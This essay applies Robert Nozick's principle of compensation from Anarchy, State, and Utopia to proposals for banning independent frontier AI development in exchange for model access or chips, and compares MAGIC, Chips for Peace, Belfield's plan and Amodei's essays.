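# Nozick's principle of compensation and the prohibition of independent AI development

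## Nozick's argument and how it carries over to AI developers

Robert Nozick (1938–2002) was an American philosopher best known for his defence of the minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces their contracts, and does nothing more. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) argued that such a state could grow out of a society with no government without anyone violating another person's rights. One step in his argument is what he called the principle of compensation, which holds that people may sometimes forbid an act that only risks harming them, but must then compensate those who wanted to perform it for the disadvantages the ban imposes.

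A similar question arises in AI policy. Suppose a leading state or company could stop others from building the most dangerous AI systems, and offered them something in return, such as the use of its own models. Would the offer make the ban legitimate, in the way Nozick thought compensation could? Nobody appears to have published an application of his principle to AI development, so this one draws on his own text and on AI proposals that resemble the principle.

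### From anarchy to a dominant agency

Nozick starts from the "state of nature" that the English philosopher John Locke described in the seventeenth century, where people have rights but no government. They may live as they please provided they do not harm anyone else's life, health, liberty or possessions. When someone harms them, they may defend themselves, take compensation, and punish the offender in proportion to the wrong. But because everyone judges his own case, people overestimate their injuries and punish too hard. The other side retaliates, and neither can convince the other that the feud is over. A weak person may be unable to enforce his rights at all.

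Nozick treats these rights as "side constraints", which are limits on what anyone may do to a person that one may not break even to prevent a greater number of violations by somebody else. A group, however large, may do only what its members were already entitled to do separately. On these premises, a government that wanted to forbid a foreign AI project would need to show that the people at risk were themselves entitled to stop it. Showing that the project was bad for the world on balance, or that many countries wanted it stopped, would not be enough.

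In a footnote, Nozick raised the question of whether side constraints may be violated to prevent "catastrophic moral horror", but said he hoped largely to avoid it. People who fear that advanced AI could kill everyone are worried about this kind of case, so leaving the question open is a bigger problem for applying his argument to AI than it was for a book about police and courts.

In the state of nature, neighbours can answer each other's calls for help, but then everyone is always on call, and any quarrelsome or paranoid member can draw the others into his disputes. So people start to hire specialists. Firms sell protection policies at various prices, and they investigate complaints before acting on them because fighting for clients who are in the wrong is expensive.

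When clients of two protection firms quarrel and the firms disagree about who is right, the firms may fight. If one firm always wins, the loser's clients switch to it. If each firm wins close to its own headquarters, a border forms between them, and clients move house or change firms. If the two are evenly matched, they may grow tired of fighting and agree to accept a third judge's rulings. In each case, nearly everyone in a given territory ends up under a single system. On Nozick's account, protection tends towards monopoly because its worth depends on how strong other people's protectors are. Unlike the second-best baker in town, who still sells edible bread, the second-best protector loses its fights. An introduction to Nozick by Essential Scholars (2023) stresses that people join these firms voluntarily, so a merger between two of them violates nobody's rights.

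The result is a dominant protective agency, a firm or federation that sells protection to nearly everyone in the territory and can overpower any rival there.

### The people who stay outside

Nozick calls the few people who never join a protective agency "independents". They practise self-help enforcement, which means that they punish wrongdoers or take compensation from them on their own judgement. He imagines that this might have happened in North America if the settlers had not driven Native Americans off their land and some Native Americans had declined to join the settlers' society around them.

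An article in Mises Wire, a libertarian publication, argues that too few independents may be left, because if winning fights draws clients to the winner, there is no clear reason for them to stop switching before everyone has joined. But Nozick's argument doesn't require many independents, since he allows that there may be only one. The objection is even weaker in the AI case, because governments have their own reasons not to depend on a foreign protector.

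As long as the independents keep operating, the dominant agency is not a state, because it does not control the use of force in its territory and protects only those who pay. Individualist anarchists such as the economist Murray Rothbard, who first interested Nozick in the subject, held that no agency could become a state without doing wrong, because it would have to suppress peaceful competitors and make some people pay for the protection of others.

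The agency could keep independents off its clients' land, but that would leave gaps in its territory and would not stop an independent who can strike from a distance. It could instead let an independent punish whom he likes and review the case afterwards, penalising him only if he was wrong, but by then an innocent client may be dead. To prevent that, the agency would need a right to stop him beforehand, when nobody knows whether he is about to do wrong. Nozick spends much of a long chapter on whether anybody has such a right.

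### Border crossings and three responses to risk

Nozick pictures a person's rights as a boundary around him. A border crossing is an act that intrudes on what those rights protect without his consent. One way to deal with crossings is to forbid them and punish offenders. Another is to let people cross and make them pay full compensation, a payment that leaves the victim no worse off than if the crossing had not happened. If *u* measures how well off the victim is, the payment *m* has to satisfy

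*u*(crossing, *m*) ≥ *u*(no crossing, no payment),

on the assumption that the victim takes reasonable steps to limit his own losses.

Allowing every boundary crossing as long as the victim is compensated would be too permissive, partly because no payment can make up for some injuries, above all death. Such a policy would also cause fear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* illustrates this with a rule under which anyone may break another person's forearm if he pays for it afterwards. Many people whose arms were never broken would still live in dread, and it would be very hard to work out which of them to compensate, who should pay, and how much. In addition, a payment that only just covers the victim's loss leaves all the profit with the person who crossed, while a victim who could bargain beforehand would have got a share. Yet a ban on all crossings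 would be too strict, since some are accidents, and in other cases nobody can find the victim beforehand to ask for consent. Nozick admits that these considerations do not settle exactly which crossings should be banned.

A merely risky act is harder still, because the crossing may never happen. Nozick lists three possible responses:

1. Forbid the act and punish anyone who does it, even if it turns out to cross no one's boundary and even if the actor pays for any harm.
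2. Allow it, and make the actor pay those whom it actually harms.
3. Allow it, and make the actor pay everyone who bears the risk, whether or not harm follows.

Nozick thinks it would be fairest to pay everyone put at risk, but measuring each risk and tracking each payment could be enormously expensive. Paying only the people harmed is far simpler, but the dead cannot collect. Nozick's solution is to let people sell, while alive, the right to whatever payment their death would bring. If a person has a one in 10,000 chance of dying from some activity and the payment would be $5 million, a company might pay him up to $500 for that right, so he gets something for bearing the risk. This works only if whoever owes the payment survives the accident, as they would in a mining disaster. No one would be left to pay after the worst outcomes that people fear from AI, so a developer could not keep a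 promise to compensate the victims.

The legal philosopher Charles Fried suggested that people would agree to let one another impose ordinary risks of death, because each wants to impose such risks on others in pursuing his own ends. Nozick replies that a child who dies from such a risk never got the benefit of imposing one. Most people are in a similar position with respect to advanced AI, because they will bear whatever risk there is but will never build a system of their own.

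### The epileptic driver and the principle of compensation

Some people who want to do something risky could never pay for the harm it might cause. Nozick's example is an epileptic who wants to drive. He might drive all his life without hurting anyone, but no one can tell in advance. Other road users would be safer, or at least feel safer, if he didn't drive. But in a society that depends on cars, being forbidden to drive is a serious disadvantage, and taxis or a chauffeur cost money. Nozick argues that others may forbid him to drive, but that those who gain the extra safety must help him get around.

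Stated this broadly, the rule covers too much. People who stop a man from playing Russian roulette on them do not owe him compensation, and neither do a factory's neighbours owe its owner compensation for forbidding a cheap but dangerous process. Nozick first tries to exclude these cases by limiting compensation to people barred from important activities that almost everyone engages in, such as driving. This fails because any act can be described in many ways. Russian roulette is a dangerous way of "having fun", the factory process is a dangerous way of "earning a living", and everyone does those things.

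So Nozick looks instead at what the ban does to the person. He counts someone as disadvantaged only if the ban handicaps them compared with people's normal situation, which is a narrower test than whether it leaves them worse off than they would have been. A factory owner who loses his most profitable method but has other profitable ones is worse off but not disadvantaged. Someone who had no other way to earn a living would be disadvantaged, and Nozick thinks that perhaps he should be compensated too. Under the principle of compensation, people who forbid "actions that only might harm others" for the sake of their own security must compensate those whom the ban disadvantages, and only for the disadvantages.

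The principle provides a rough test of whether a ban is worth having. If the added security is worth less to the prohibitors than the compensation they would owe the people the ban disadvantages, they will be unwilling to pay it, and there will be no ban. The test works only if the prohibitors actually pay, and a party strong enough to impose a ban without paying can avoid it.

Nozick argues that people can have a right to forbid an act on condition that they compensate the person they forbid. He therefore rejects the objection that they either have a right to forbid the act and owe nothing, or have no such right and should leave the driver alone. He also explains why the prohibitors need not first buy the driver's agreement at whatever price he can get. Someone who pays another person merely not to endanger him ends up no better off than if that person did not exist. Nozick calls such a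 deal an unproductive exchange, and he sees no reason why the person who abstains should profit from it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the point using the legal distinction between property rules and liability rules. A property rule requires others to get the holder's consent before they act, while a liability rule lets them act without it if they pay compensation. On the encyclopedia's reading, Nozick's reply to the anarchist depends on giving moderately risky outsiders only liability-rule claims, which fits poorly with the rest of the book, where he writes that people may not be used without their consent and treats ownership as a right to decide. Nozick warned against treating the principle as compensation for an ordinary border crossing, because that would require restoring everyone affected to his earlier position, and the principle requires less. On either reading,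 the outsider loses the choice and receives compensation for only part of his loss. Anyone who thinks rights protect the choice itself will disagree with Nozick here.

The encyclopedia also sorts outsiders by how dangerous they are. The agency may suppress outlaws and reckless people without compensating them. It has no grounds for interfering with outsiders whose methods are about as reliable as its own. Compensation applies to people between those extremes, and much of any argument about AI will be about where a given developer falls on that scale.

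### From a ban to a minimal state

An independent who decides guilt by reading tea leaves may well punish an innocent person. Nozick argues that anyone may defend himself against a method that is unreliable or not known to be reliable, and the agency's clients transfer this right to the agency. The agency claims no right that others lack, but only it is strong enough to act on its own judgement against everyone else, a position Nozick calls a *de facto* monopoly. It has become what he calls an ultraminimal state, which controls all use of force except immediate self-defence but protects only its paying clients.

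Under the ban, the independent can no longer credibly threaten to punish a client who robs or injures him. This is a serious disadvantage even if he would never have punished anyone wrongly, so by the principle of compensation the clients must compensate him. Nozick argues that protecting him against the agency's clients is cheaper than waiting until one of them wrongs him and then paying for the damage. Otherwise, people in general would insure against losses instead of buying protection.

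This protection is narrower than a full policy. It covers the independent's disputes with paying clients, against whom he may no longer use self-help. The agency may not interfere when two independents settle a dispute by a method they both accept. It may charge him up to the monetary cost of self-help, and must subsidise him if he cannot afford the rest without disadvantage. He may refuse the arrangement. Because the protection is partial, most clients have no reason to drop their policies in the hope of getting it free. Because the agency now protects everyone in the territory, at least against its own clients, it has become a minimal state.

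*Minimal State*, an article on libertarianism.org, describes the ultraminimal state as unstable because the agency has a moral duty to move on from it at once. The instability is purely moral. An agency with a monopoly of force could keep the monopoly and withhold the protection, but Nozick claims that its operators would act wrongly if they did.

Nozick also considers a society that forbids some ordinary activity to people without liability insurance. The society must compensate those whom the rule disadvantages, and they can use the money to buy insurance, which exempts them from the ban. Compensation can thus make the risky act safe enough to permit. Applied to AI, this suggests that, as an alternative to sharing models, the party that forbids development could pay for the safeguards that would let others build.

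### The parts of the argument in the AI case

The closest existing proposals contain some elements of Nozick's argument. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting the advance of dangerous AI capabilities while people keep access to current, safe AI applications. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Their plan includes a forbidden act and something that looks like compensation. But countries would join the agreement by consent, whereas Nozick's agency imposes its ban without asking. It is also doubtful whether continued access to what people already use counts as compensation. An epileptic who is forbidden to drive but may still ride a bicycle is under a narrower ban, but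 he has not been given anything in return for not driving.

With those cautions, the parts of Nozick's argument correspond to the AI case as follows, where "model access" means permission to use a model that someone else controls, usually over the internet and on the owner's terms.

| Part | In Nozick | In AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | The dominant protective agency | The dominant party: a state, alliance or developer that would forbid others to build certain AI systems |
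| Clients | People who buy its protection | The dominant party's citizens, allies or customers, whom the ban is meant to make safer |
| Independent | A person who belongs to no agency and enforces his own rights | An independent developer: a state, company or group that builds advanced AI outside the dominant party's control |
| Forbidden act | Punishing clients by unreliable methods | Building AI systems that might do grave harm |
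| Compensation | Protection against the agency's clients | Model access, or protection against the dominant party and its allies |

Nozick's argument fits most closely when a state wants its own AI for defence. Like the independent, such a state wants to deter those who might wrong it, and to judge for itself when it has been wronged. The value of military AI, like that of protection, also depends on what rivals have. A ban would weaken the state's threats, as the ban on self-help weakens the independent's. If that is the disadvantage, the matching compensation in kind is security. Access to a model that writes software or helps with medical research would be welcome but would not reduce the disadvantage. However, Nozick's agency protects the independent from the agency's clients, whereas a dominant state may itself be the power that the other state fears, in which case it would owe that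 state protection against itself.

A company that wants to build AI for profit is more like the factory owner. It enforces nobody's rights, and if it loses its most lucrative product but has others, it is not disadvantaged in Nozick's sense and can claim no compensation under the principle. Nozick was writing about the enforcement of rights, so his two main results do not apply equally well to technology. He stated the principle of compensation with the example of a driver and tested it on a factory, so one can reasonably apply it to any risky activity, including training an AI model. His further result is that whoever forbids people to enforce their own rights must protect them, and becomes a legitimate state by doing so. This depends on the forbidden act having been a means of protection, so it has no obvious counterpart for a start-up that is no longer allowed to train large models.

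A ban on independent AI development would also protect different people. An independent who judges guilt by reading tea leaves endangers the agency's clients, whereas a runaway AI system might endanger everyone, including its developer and the country that hosted it. An independent developer could therefore be safer under the ban imposed on it. Nozick would not let the dominant party justify the ban this way. He holds that a state may not forbid people to do something in order to protect those same people, so the case for a ban has to rest on the danger to others.

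Nozick's independents are a tiny minority in a territory where nearly everyone else has freely hired the same agency. No AI developer or government has most of humanity as clients, and an ordinary government taxes its citizens whether or not they want its services. Nozick's agency also gained its position without violating anyone's rights, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets Nozick as holding that a state's legitimacy depends on such a history. It finds this view hard to accept because a state with a bad past may behave well now. But if Nozick is right about this, a dominant party would have to defend how it gained its lead as well as the terms of its offer.

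Nozick's argument fits worst when two rival great powers both have advanced AI and neither can overpower the other. His closest case is two evenly matched firms that agree on a common judge, which he counts as one federal system. The encyclopedia points out that the firms may go on competing, perhaps too much for the whole to be a state, and Mises Wire objects that Nozick seems to have created a single dominant agency by definition. Great powers with no common judge are even further from forming one system. On Nozick's premises, each has the same right to defend itself against the other's dangerous projects, but neither can exercise it without risking a war. Any restraint will have to come from a bargain, whereas Nozick devised the principle of compensation for prohibitors who can impose a ban without bargaining.

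## The case for forbidding independent AI development and sharing access in return

A dominant party might be able to stop everyone else from building frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. It could do so and give the other developers nothing, or it could leave them alone and accept the risk. Nozick's principle of compensation suggests a middle course, in which the dominant party stops the others but shares access to its own models in return.

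### The argument step by step

Put together from Nozick's premises, the argument runs like this:

1. Some independent developers would build AI systems that put other people at serious risk. Those people have not agreed to bear the risk, and the developers could not make good the worst of the harm.
2. People may protect themselves against such a risk by stopping the activity that causes it, and they may have a stronger party do this for them.
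3. Nobody can tell in advance which projects would end in harm, so a ban that stops the dangerous ones will also stop some that would have harmed no one.
4. The ban will disadvantage some of the developers it stops, in Nozick's narrow sense of the word.
5. Those who forbid an act that only might harm others, for the sake of their own security, must make up the disadvantages that the ban imposes.
6. The dominant party may therefore forbid independent development on its clients' behalf, provided that it compensates the developers whom the ban disadvantages.
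7. Model access is the cheapest way to compensate them, because the dominant party already has the models and because access replaces much of what the developers lost. The dominant party should therefore pay in access.

The argument applies even to developers who are well-meaning and careful. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) divides the catastrophes that future frontier models might cause into misuse, such as helping someone engineer a pathogen, and accidents, such as people losing control of AI agents. A well-meaning developer could cause either. O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, thought at the time that there was enough cause for concern to start planning, but that governments would need more evidence before they intervened. The argument needs that evidence too, because nobody has a right to prohibit development that poses no serious risk.

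Developers are owed compensation because the ban stops harmless projects along with harmful ones, but a developer need not prove that its own project was harmless to claim it. Nozick's epileptic gets help with his taxi fares whether or not he would have crashed, since nobody will ever find out. Likewise, a dominant party could refuse compensation only by showing that the developer was reckless, not by arguing that the project might have ended badly, since that is true of every project under the ban.

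The claim that access is the cheapest payment rests on the economics of AI. Training a frontier model is very expensive, while serving one more customer costs only the computing that customer uses. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) cites a forecast that by 2027 a leading developer may spend as much as $1 billion on computing for a single training run. A forbidden developer with good access could use a comparable model without that expense. Nozick's agency similarly saves money when it protects independents instead of compensating them after they are injured.

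One can accept the first six steps and still reject the last. Dennis and colleagues point out that recipients may value money more than goods or services of equal worth, because they can spend it as they like. Access is better compensation than money only if it costs the dominant party much less to provide than it is worth to the recipient, and only for the part of the loss that using someone else's model can make up for.

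There is also a practical argument for compensation. A state that expects to share in the benefits of AI has less to fear from losing a race to build it, so it may gain more by cutting its own programme than by continuing, provided it trusts the promise to share. However, Dennis and colleagues also cite models of competition in which sharing technology narrows the gap between leader and follower, drawing the follower into a race it would otherwise have avoided. A dominant party would therefore have to share the use of its models without sharing the means of building rivals.

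### Proposals that trade access for restraint

The first detailed proposals of this kind date from 2023. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible institutions, including a Frontier AI Collaborative. This would be an international partnership of governments and companies that acquired or developed advanced AI and distributed it, mainly to societies that the market serves badly. More speculatively, Ho and colleagues suggested offering membership and access to countries that agreed to regulate AI more strictly or limit its military use. This restraint is mild, since members could still build frontier models under stricter rules. Ho and colleagues also doubted whether the Collaborative could share systems powerful enough to affect international stability without spreading dangerous technology.

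Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, went much further. They proposed making one secure facility, run under an international treaty, the only place in the world where advanced AI could be developed. The signatory states would forbid all other training runs above a set amount of computing, and they suggested a limit of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. OpenAI's GPT-4, which was already on sale, had taken about twenty times as much. Work on narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, could continue.

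The signatories would share what MAGIC produced. Hausenloy and colleagues expected scientific discoveries first, which cost almost nothing to pass on, and later the profits from safe general-purpose systems. But MAGIC would stop building whenever it could not show that its systems were safe, so those profits might take many years to arrive, if they came at all, while the ban would impose its disadvantages from the first day. Hausenloy and colleagues also describe a field led by a handful of American companies. These companies would lose their main business, but the benefits would go to member states.

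O'Keefe's plan comes closest to Nozick's language. Its members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI, and prevent non-members from acquiring high-risk systems. O'Keefe writes that benefit-sharing "compensates states for the costs associated with safety regulation and nonproliferation". Recipient states could choose among subsidised model access, help in adapting models to local needs, computing capacity for running them, training for their own experts, and cash. They would also have a large say in designing the scheme. O'Keefe warns against giving states anything they could keep after breaking the agreement, such as chips or a model's trained parameters. This favours access the provider can switch off.

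Chips are the payment in a plan by Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Belfield describes four institutions that could develop over years or decades:

- national regulation of the largest training runs;
- an international agency that sets standards and checks compliance;
- an agreement to export the most advanced chips only to states that comply with the agency's standards;
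- a joint project in which the United States, its allies and leading companies would train frontier models together.

Under the export agreement, a state that accepts oversight can buy chips and build its own AI. This is closer to Nozick's insurance example than to his driver example, because the state avoids the ban by making its activity safe enough. The joint project would do more to replace independent development, since it would absorb the remaining projects in its later stages. Belfield notes that advanced chips go out of date within years or even months, so a state cannot stockpile them and the exporters keep their leverage. He also expects critics to complain that the agreement unfairly separates states that are allowed a dangerous capability from those that are not.

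Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a more openly competitive version in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, an article in the Journal of Political Risk, quotes the main passage. A coalition of democracies would use AI to gain military superiority and offer to share AI's benefits with more and more countries in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. The article calls the benefits a "sweetener" to stop autocracies from competing, and adds that the same technology would then help defeat their censorship. An autocratic government would be unlikely to regard that as making up for its loss. The physicist Max Tegmark rejects the strategy as fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security, whatever one's geopolitical preferences.

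In January 2026 Amodei published a sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to Semafor, it urges democracies to outpace autocracies while taking care to avoid catastrophe, and discusses controls on chip exports to China.

American policy debate has mostly treated restriction and access separately. Near the end of its term, the Biden administration published the "AI diffusion rule", which sorted every country into one of three groups and regulated exports of advanced chips and the storage of advanced models' parameters. In May 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, reported that the Trump administration intended to repeal the rule. In July, another think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), recommended that the United States help other countries get useful AI applications, which it said would reduce their demand for their own frontier-scale computing.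 Such a policy would make independent AI development less attractive without forbidding it.

A developer can also promise in advance to stand aside. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. It suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and left the details to case-by-case agreements. The clause sets no payment for standing aside and lets OpenAI judge whether a rival qualifies. OpenAI has since continued to compete with the other leading developers.

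A company's promises to share can also be fragile. Dennis and colleagues recall that OpenAI initially capped its investors' returns, and anything above the cap was to go to a non-profit organisation. According to press reports they cite, by early 2025 it was planning to move away from this arrangement to attract investors.

Side by side, the main proposals look like this:

| Proposal | Who restrains whom | What is on offer | Who sets the terms |
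|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | States accept limits on their own AI | Access to the Collaborative's systems | Members of the governance regime |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Signatory states restrain every developer outside MAGIC | Discoveries and profits, for signatories | The treaty's members |
| O'Keefe | Members regulate their own developers and keep high-risk AI from non-members | Model access, computing capacity, training or cash, for members | Members, with recipients helping to design the benefits |
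| Belfield | Chip exporters restrain states that do not comply with common standards | Advanced chips, for states that comply | An international agency, backed by the exporters |
| Amodei's 2024 essay | A coalition of democracies restrains its rivals | A share of AI's benefits, for states that support the coalition | The coalition |

### Compensation and inducement

In Nozick's sense, a party owes compensation when it has imposed a ban without the other party's agreement. Most of these proposals instead offer inducements, which are meant to win agreement. Ho et al. and Hausenloy et al. both describe the benefits as incentives to join. O'Keefe speaks of compensation, but he would give it to the states that sign and cut off those that do not comply.

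If Nozick's principle of compensation applies to AI at all, the dominant party must compensate a state that refuses to sign and that the members then prevent from building AI. That state is in the position of Nozick's independent. A state that signs freely has consented to the restraint, and its consent is enough to justify the restraint, so the principle does not require payment to that state.

Export controls forbid sales that both the company and its customer want, so a government that imposes them to stop a foreign project would have to ask, on Nozick's principle, whom the ban disadvantages. A defender of these plans could reply that the members only decline to sell their chips, and that nobody has a right to buy from an unwilling seller. That would be a fair answer from a single company that chose its own customers, but export controls also bind companies that are willing to sell.

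The two kinds of payment also have different benchmarks. Let *A* stand for how well off a state would be if it accepted an offer, *R* for how well off it would be if it refused, and *N* for the lowest level at which the ban would no longer leave it disadvantaged. An inducement succeeds if

*A* > *R*,

whereas compensation requires

*A* ≥ *N*.

Suppose *N* is 100, a state without advanced chips is at 40, and an offer of model access would raise it to 60. The state will accept, because 60 is more than 40, but the offer still falls well short of what the principle requires. The dominant party can also make the same offer more attractive by tightening its export controls, which lowers *R* without changing *N*. Dennis and colleagues describe a similar tactic, in which leading AI states could restrict technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offer to ease the restrictions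 in return for agreements that mainly preserve their lead.

An inducement can also exceed compensation, because it depends on how much trouble a state can cause rather than on how badly the ban hampers it. A state close to building a dangerous system could demand a very high price for stopping, and others might start projects just to be paid to stop. Nozick's rule against profiting from an unproductive exchange would forbid such a premium. The right level of compensation is difficult to set, however, especially as most states have never built a frontier model.

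If access were compensation, the dominant party would have less freedom to attach conditions to it. It could reasonably withhold a model's parameters and monitor use for attempts to make weapons, because these conditions guard against the danger that justified the ban. It could not also demand diplomatic support, exclusive use of its companies' cloud services, or help in promoting democracy, because it would already owe the access. Dennis and colleagues list diplomatic support among the things that leading AI states might seek in exchange for benefits, which may be acceptable if the exchange is a voluntary bargain rather than compensation.

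Dennis and colleagues worry that a country could come to rely on foreign AI for its economy and public services, and that the provider could then threaten to cut it off unless it adopted certain policies. A party that offers access as an inducement may be free to stop providing it when the agreement ends. On Nozick's view, however, a party's right to forbid depends on compensating those it restricts, so a dominant party that cut off the access it owed would lose its justification for the ban. This may not help a country much if it has already closed its own laboratories.

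Compensation would also go to different people than benefit-sharing would. Dennis and colleagues give three motives for sharing AI's benefits: economic growth in poorer countries, those countries' control over their own technology, and the geopolitical aims of leading states. Only the last includes trading benefits for restraint. Fairness or humanity can be a reason to share with a poor country that never planned to build a frontier model, and that reason would hold without any ban. Compensation is owed for losses that the ban causes. Taken literally, the principle might even require a poor country that helped enforce MAGIC's ban to help compensate an American company that the ban disadvantaged.

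The developers with the strongest claims might be those that the dominant party least wants to help. Dennis and colleagues report that, as of January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not offer their main models in China or Russia. But they also suggest that if the United States gained an extremely dominant position in AI, it could share some benefits with competitor states, in a restricted and conditional form, to reassure them that it would preserve their fundamental economic and security interests. This comes closer than the other proposals to Nozick's agency, which protects the independent against the agency's own clients. Dennis and colleagues expect it to be harder, both politically and for security, than sharing with friendly states.

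## The case for forbidding it and owing nothing

Whether a dominant party would owe anything for banning independent AI development depends on which of Nozick's examples the ban resembles. If it is like forbidding a person with epilepsy to drive, some developers have a claim to compensation. If it is like stopping a game of Russian roulette or a factory's dangerous process, the dominant party could forbid the work without compensating anyone.

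### Why the roulette player and the factory owner get nothing

Playing Russian roulette on someone endangers his life so much that he may defend himself. Nozick describes the factory process, however, as efficient and, if all goes well, harmless. If it is forbidden, its owner is owed nothing because he can use other profitable methods, even though everyone else may choose their most profitable options, which happen to be safe.

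The amount of danger matters too, since compensation applies only to moderate risks. In an essay for libertarianism.org, the philosopher Eric Mack, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Nozick, imagines a dead tree with a 10% chance of falling on the house next door in a storm. The owner of that house may insist that the tree come down, but may have to pay the tree surgeon.

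Roulette with a ten-chambered revolver also carries a 10% risk, yet nobody would think that the victim owed the player anything. One reason is that the harm is worse, and another is that the player creates the danger himself and could stop without losing anything, while the neighbour just happens to own a dying tree. An AI developer also creates the danger through its own work, but it usually has a better purpose than the roulette player and more to lose by stopping.

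On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, Nozick starts from the view that people who stop a moderately risky act owe no payment, because they only make themselves less likely to be harmed. A developer would therefore get nothing unless it could show that the ban disadvantaged it, for instance because it could not afford a safer method. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* suggest that if people have a full right not to face unreliable methods of punishment, which nobody may override by paying, they may suppress those methods and the question of compensation never arises. If they had the same kind of right against dangerous AI projects, a developer would have no claim to compensation even if the ban ruined it.

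Nozick did not go that far. He was willing to consider compensating even someone who could enjoy nothing except playing Russian roulette on another person, using a gun with 100,000 chambers, though he called the supposition extravagant.

Training a frontier model looks more like the factory process than like driving. Few organisations do it, and most of those could train smaller models or build products on someone else's. Most people who need AI need only to use it. However, the factory owner's competitors earn their living safely, whereas a dominant party that kept training frontier models would be running the process it had forbidden to others. The factory example supports a ban without payment much better if the dominant party also stops, or can show that its own process is safer.

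A 1975 review of Nozick's book in the magazine *Reason* described a case closer to AI, in which someone runs a machine on his own land. The machine probably won't explode, but it might destroy the whole neighbourhood. If the risk is grave enough, the neighbours may stop him as they would stop the roulette player. If the risk is moderate, they owe him compensation only if he cannot manage without the machine. The reviewer left readers to decide whether Nozick's approach to such risks was justified, calling this a "very strenuous" exercise.

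### Charging others for not building

A developer might reply that it should be free to name its price for stopping, as a landowner may for selling a field. Nozick's answer relies on his idea of an unproductive exchange. *Blackmail, Unproductive Exchanges, Fraud, and the Libertarian Theory of Voluntariness* (Wysocki, 2024) sets out its two conditions. The first is that the buyer would be no worse off if the seller had never had anything to do with him. The second is that the buyer is paying for relief from a threat that exists only because the seller hopes to be paid, so the buyer would lose nothing if such deals were impossible.

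Nozick imagines a neighbour who plans to put up an ugly structure on his own land. If the neighbour really wants the structure, only the first condition holds, and paying him to give it up is an ordinary purchase. If he drew up the plans only to be paid for dropping them, both conditions hold, and he is like a blackmailer who has no other use for the secret he is keeping.

A writer who comes across a secret while researching a book may charge for leaving it out, but only as much as he would lose in royalties. If the secret would earn him an extra $10,000 and its subject would pay $200,000 to suppress it, he may ask for $10,000. A blackmailer who would never have published the secret and could not sell it to anyone else loses nothing by keeping quiet, so he may not charge anything.

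A government that announced a frontier AI project only so that others would pay to end it would therefore have no claim to compensation. A government that would have built the system anyway, for its own purposes, is not a blackmailer. But if its project was risky enough to forbid, Nozick would allow it compensation only for the disadvantages the ban imposes, which may be much less than it expected to gain. The comparison with blackmail applies to few developers, because most want to build for profit, research or security. It is mainly useful for deterring people from starting projects in order to be bought out.

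Mack has criticised this part of Nozick's theory for decades. In a 1981 essay that Wysocki quotes, he pointed out that Nozick allows an act to be prohibited either because it violates rights or because refraining from it is unproductive. The second ground is surprising in a theory where rights are supposed to determine when people may use force. Wysocki concludes that libertarians should ignore productivity and ask instead whether there is fraud. By that standard, a government that took money to cancel a project would be committing fraud if it never meant to build it, but not if it fully intended to.

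The second condition also depends on motives that outsiders often cannot discover. *In Defense of Blackmail* (Mack 1982) replies mainly to Jeffrie Murphy, whose position Mack thought close to Nozick's. To apply the test, one has to know what the blackmailer would have done if he had known that nobody could pay him. The test would be even harder to apply to a national AI programme, whose backers may want it for different reasons. Motives can also change. Wysocki describes a bluffer who carries out his threat so that people will take him seriously next time. A government whose bluff had failed might build its AI for the same reason.

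Mack's other objection concerns boycotts. Suppose customers threaten to leave a shop unless it stops discriminating in hiring, though they would reluctantly keep shopping there if it refused. If the owner gives in, he has changed his policy only to keep business he would have had anyway. Mack argues that this is so similar to blackmail that anyone who would permit the boycott should permit blackmail too. A dominant party might also fail Nozick's test. If a government blocked chip sales that its companies wanted to make, only so that it could trade the restriction away later, foreign buyers would be paying for relief from a threat created solely to get that payment.

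In the encyclopedia's notes, Mack points out that the principle of compensation covers acts that "might harm" others, whereas one would expect Nozick to say acts that might violate their rights. The difference matters for AI because a foreign company can harm its competitors by making a better product. If harm were enough to justify a ban, a dominant party could shut down foreign laboratories to protect its own industry, provided it compensated those it disadvantaged. The argument for a ban should therefore rest on danger to people's lives and property, which their rights protect.

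Mack defends blackmail only when the blackmailer threatens something he is entitled to do. Mack's defense does not cover extortion, such as demanding money not to beat someone up. So even if Mack is right, a developer could not charge others for abandoning a project that would violate their rights. If the developer was entitled to build the system, it could ask any price. It therefore matters more whether building the system would wrong anyone than whether the payment would be productive.

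### Arguments from the AI debate

*AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, an essay posted on an online forum in 2023, argues that building artificial general intelligence (AGI) would wrong people. A person may stake his own life on a bet that could make him rich, but a developer whose system might destroy the world is also staking the lives of everyone else, including people who have never heard of AI. The fact that they would benefit if the bet succeeded does not justify it. The essay compares this to dragging a short-sighted man into an alley, drugging him and correcting his eyesight. Even if the operation goes well, the surgeon has taken away the man's choice. On this view, a developer who is made to stop has no better claim to compensation than the surgeon would if he were stopped.

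The essay also argues that AGI would be aggressive even if it reliably did what its makers wanted, because it would impose their values on everyone else. This argument is much harder to fit into Nozick's theory. A religion that loses its followers to a new way of life may suffer badly, but nobody has violated its rights unless they used force or fraud. The first reader to comment objected that the basic argument would also condemn industrialisation, and preferred a society where people may build and sell technology as long as they obey the law. This objection is strong against the complaint about values but weaker against the complaint about extinction, since the early factories did not threaten to kill everyone.

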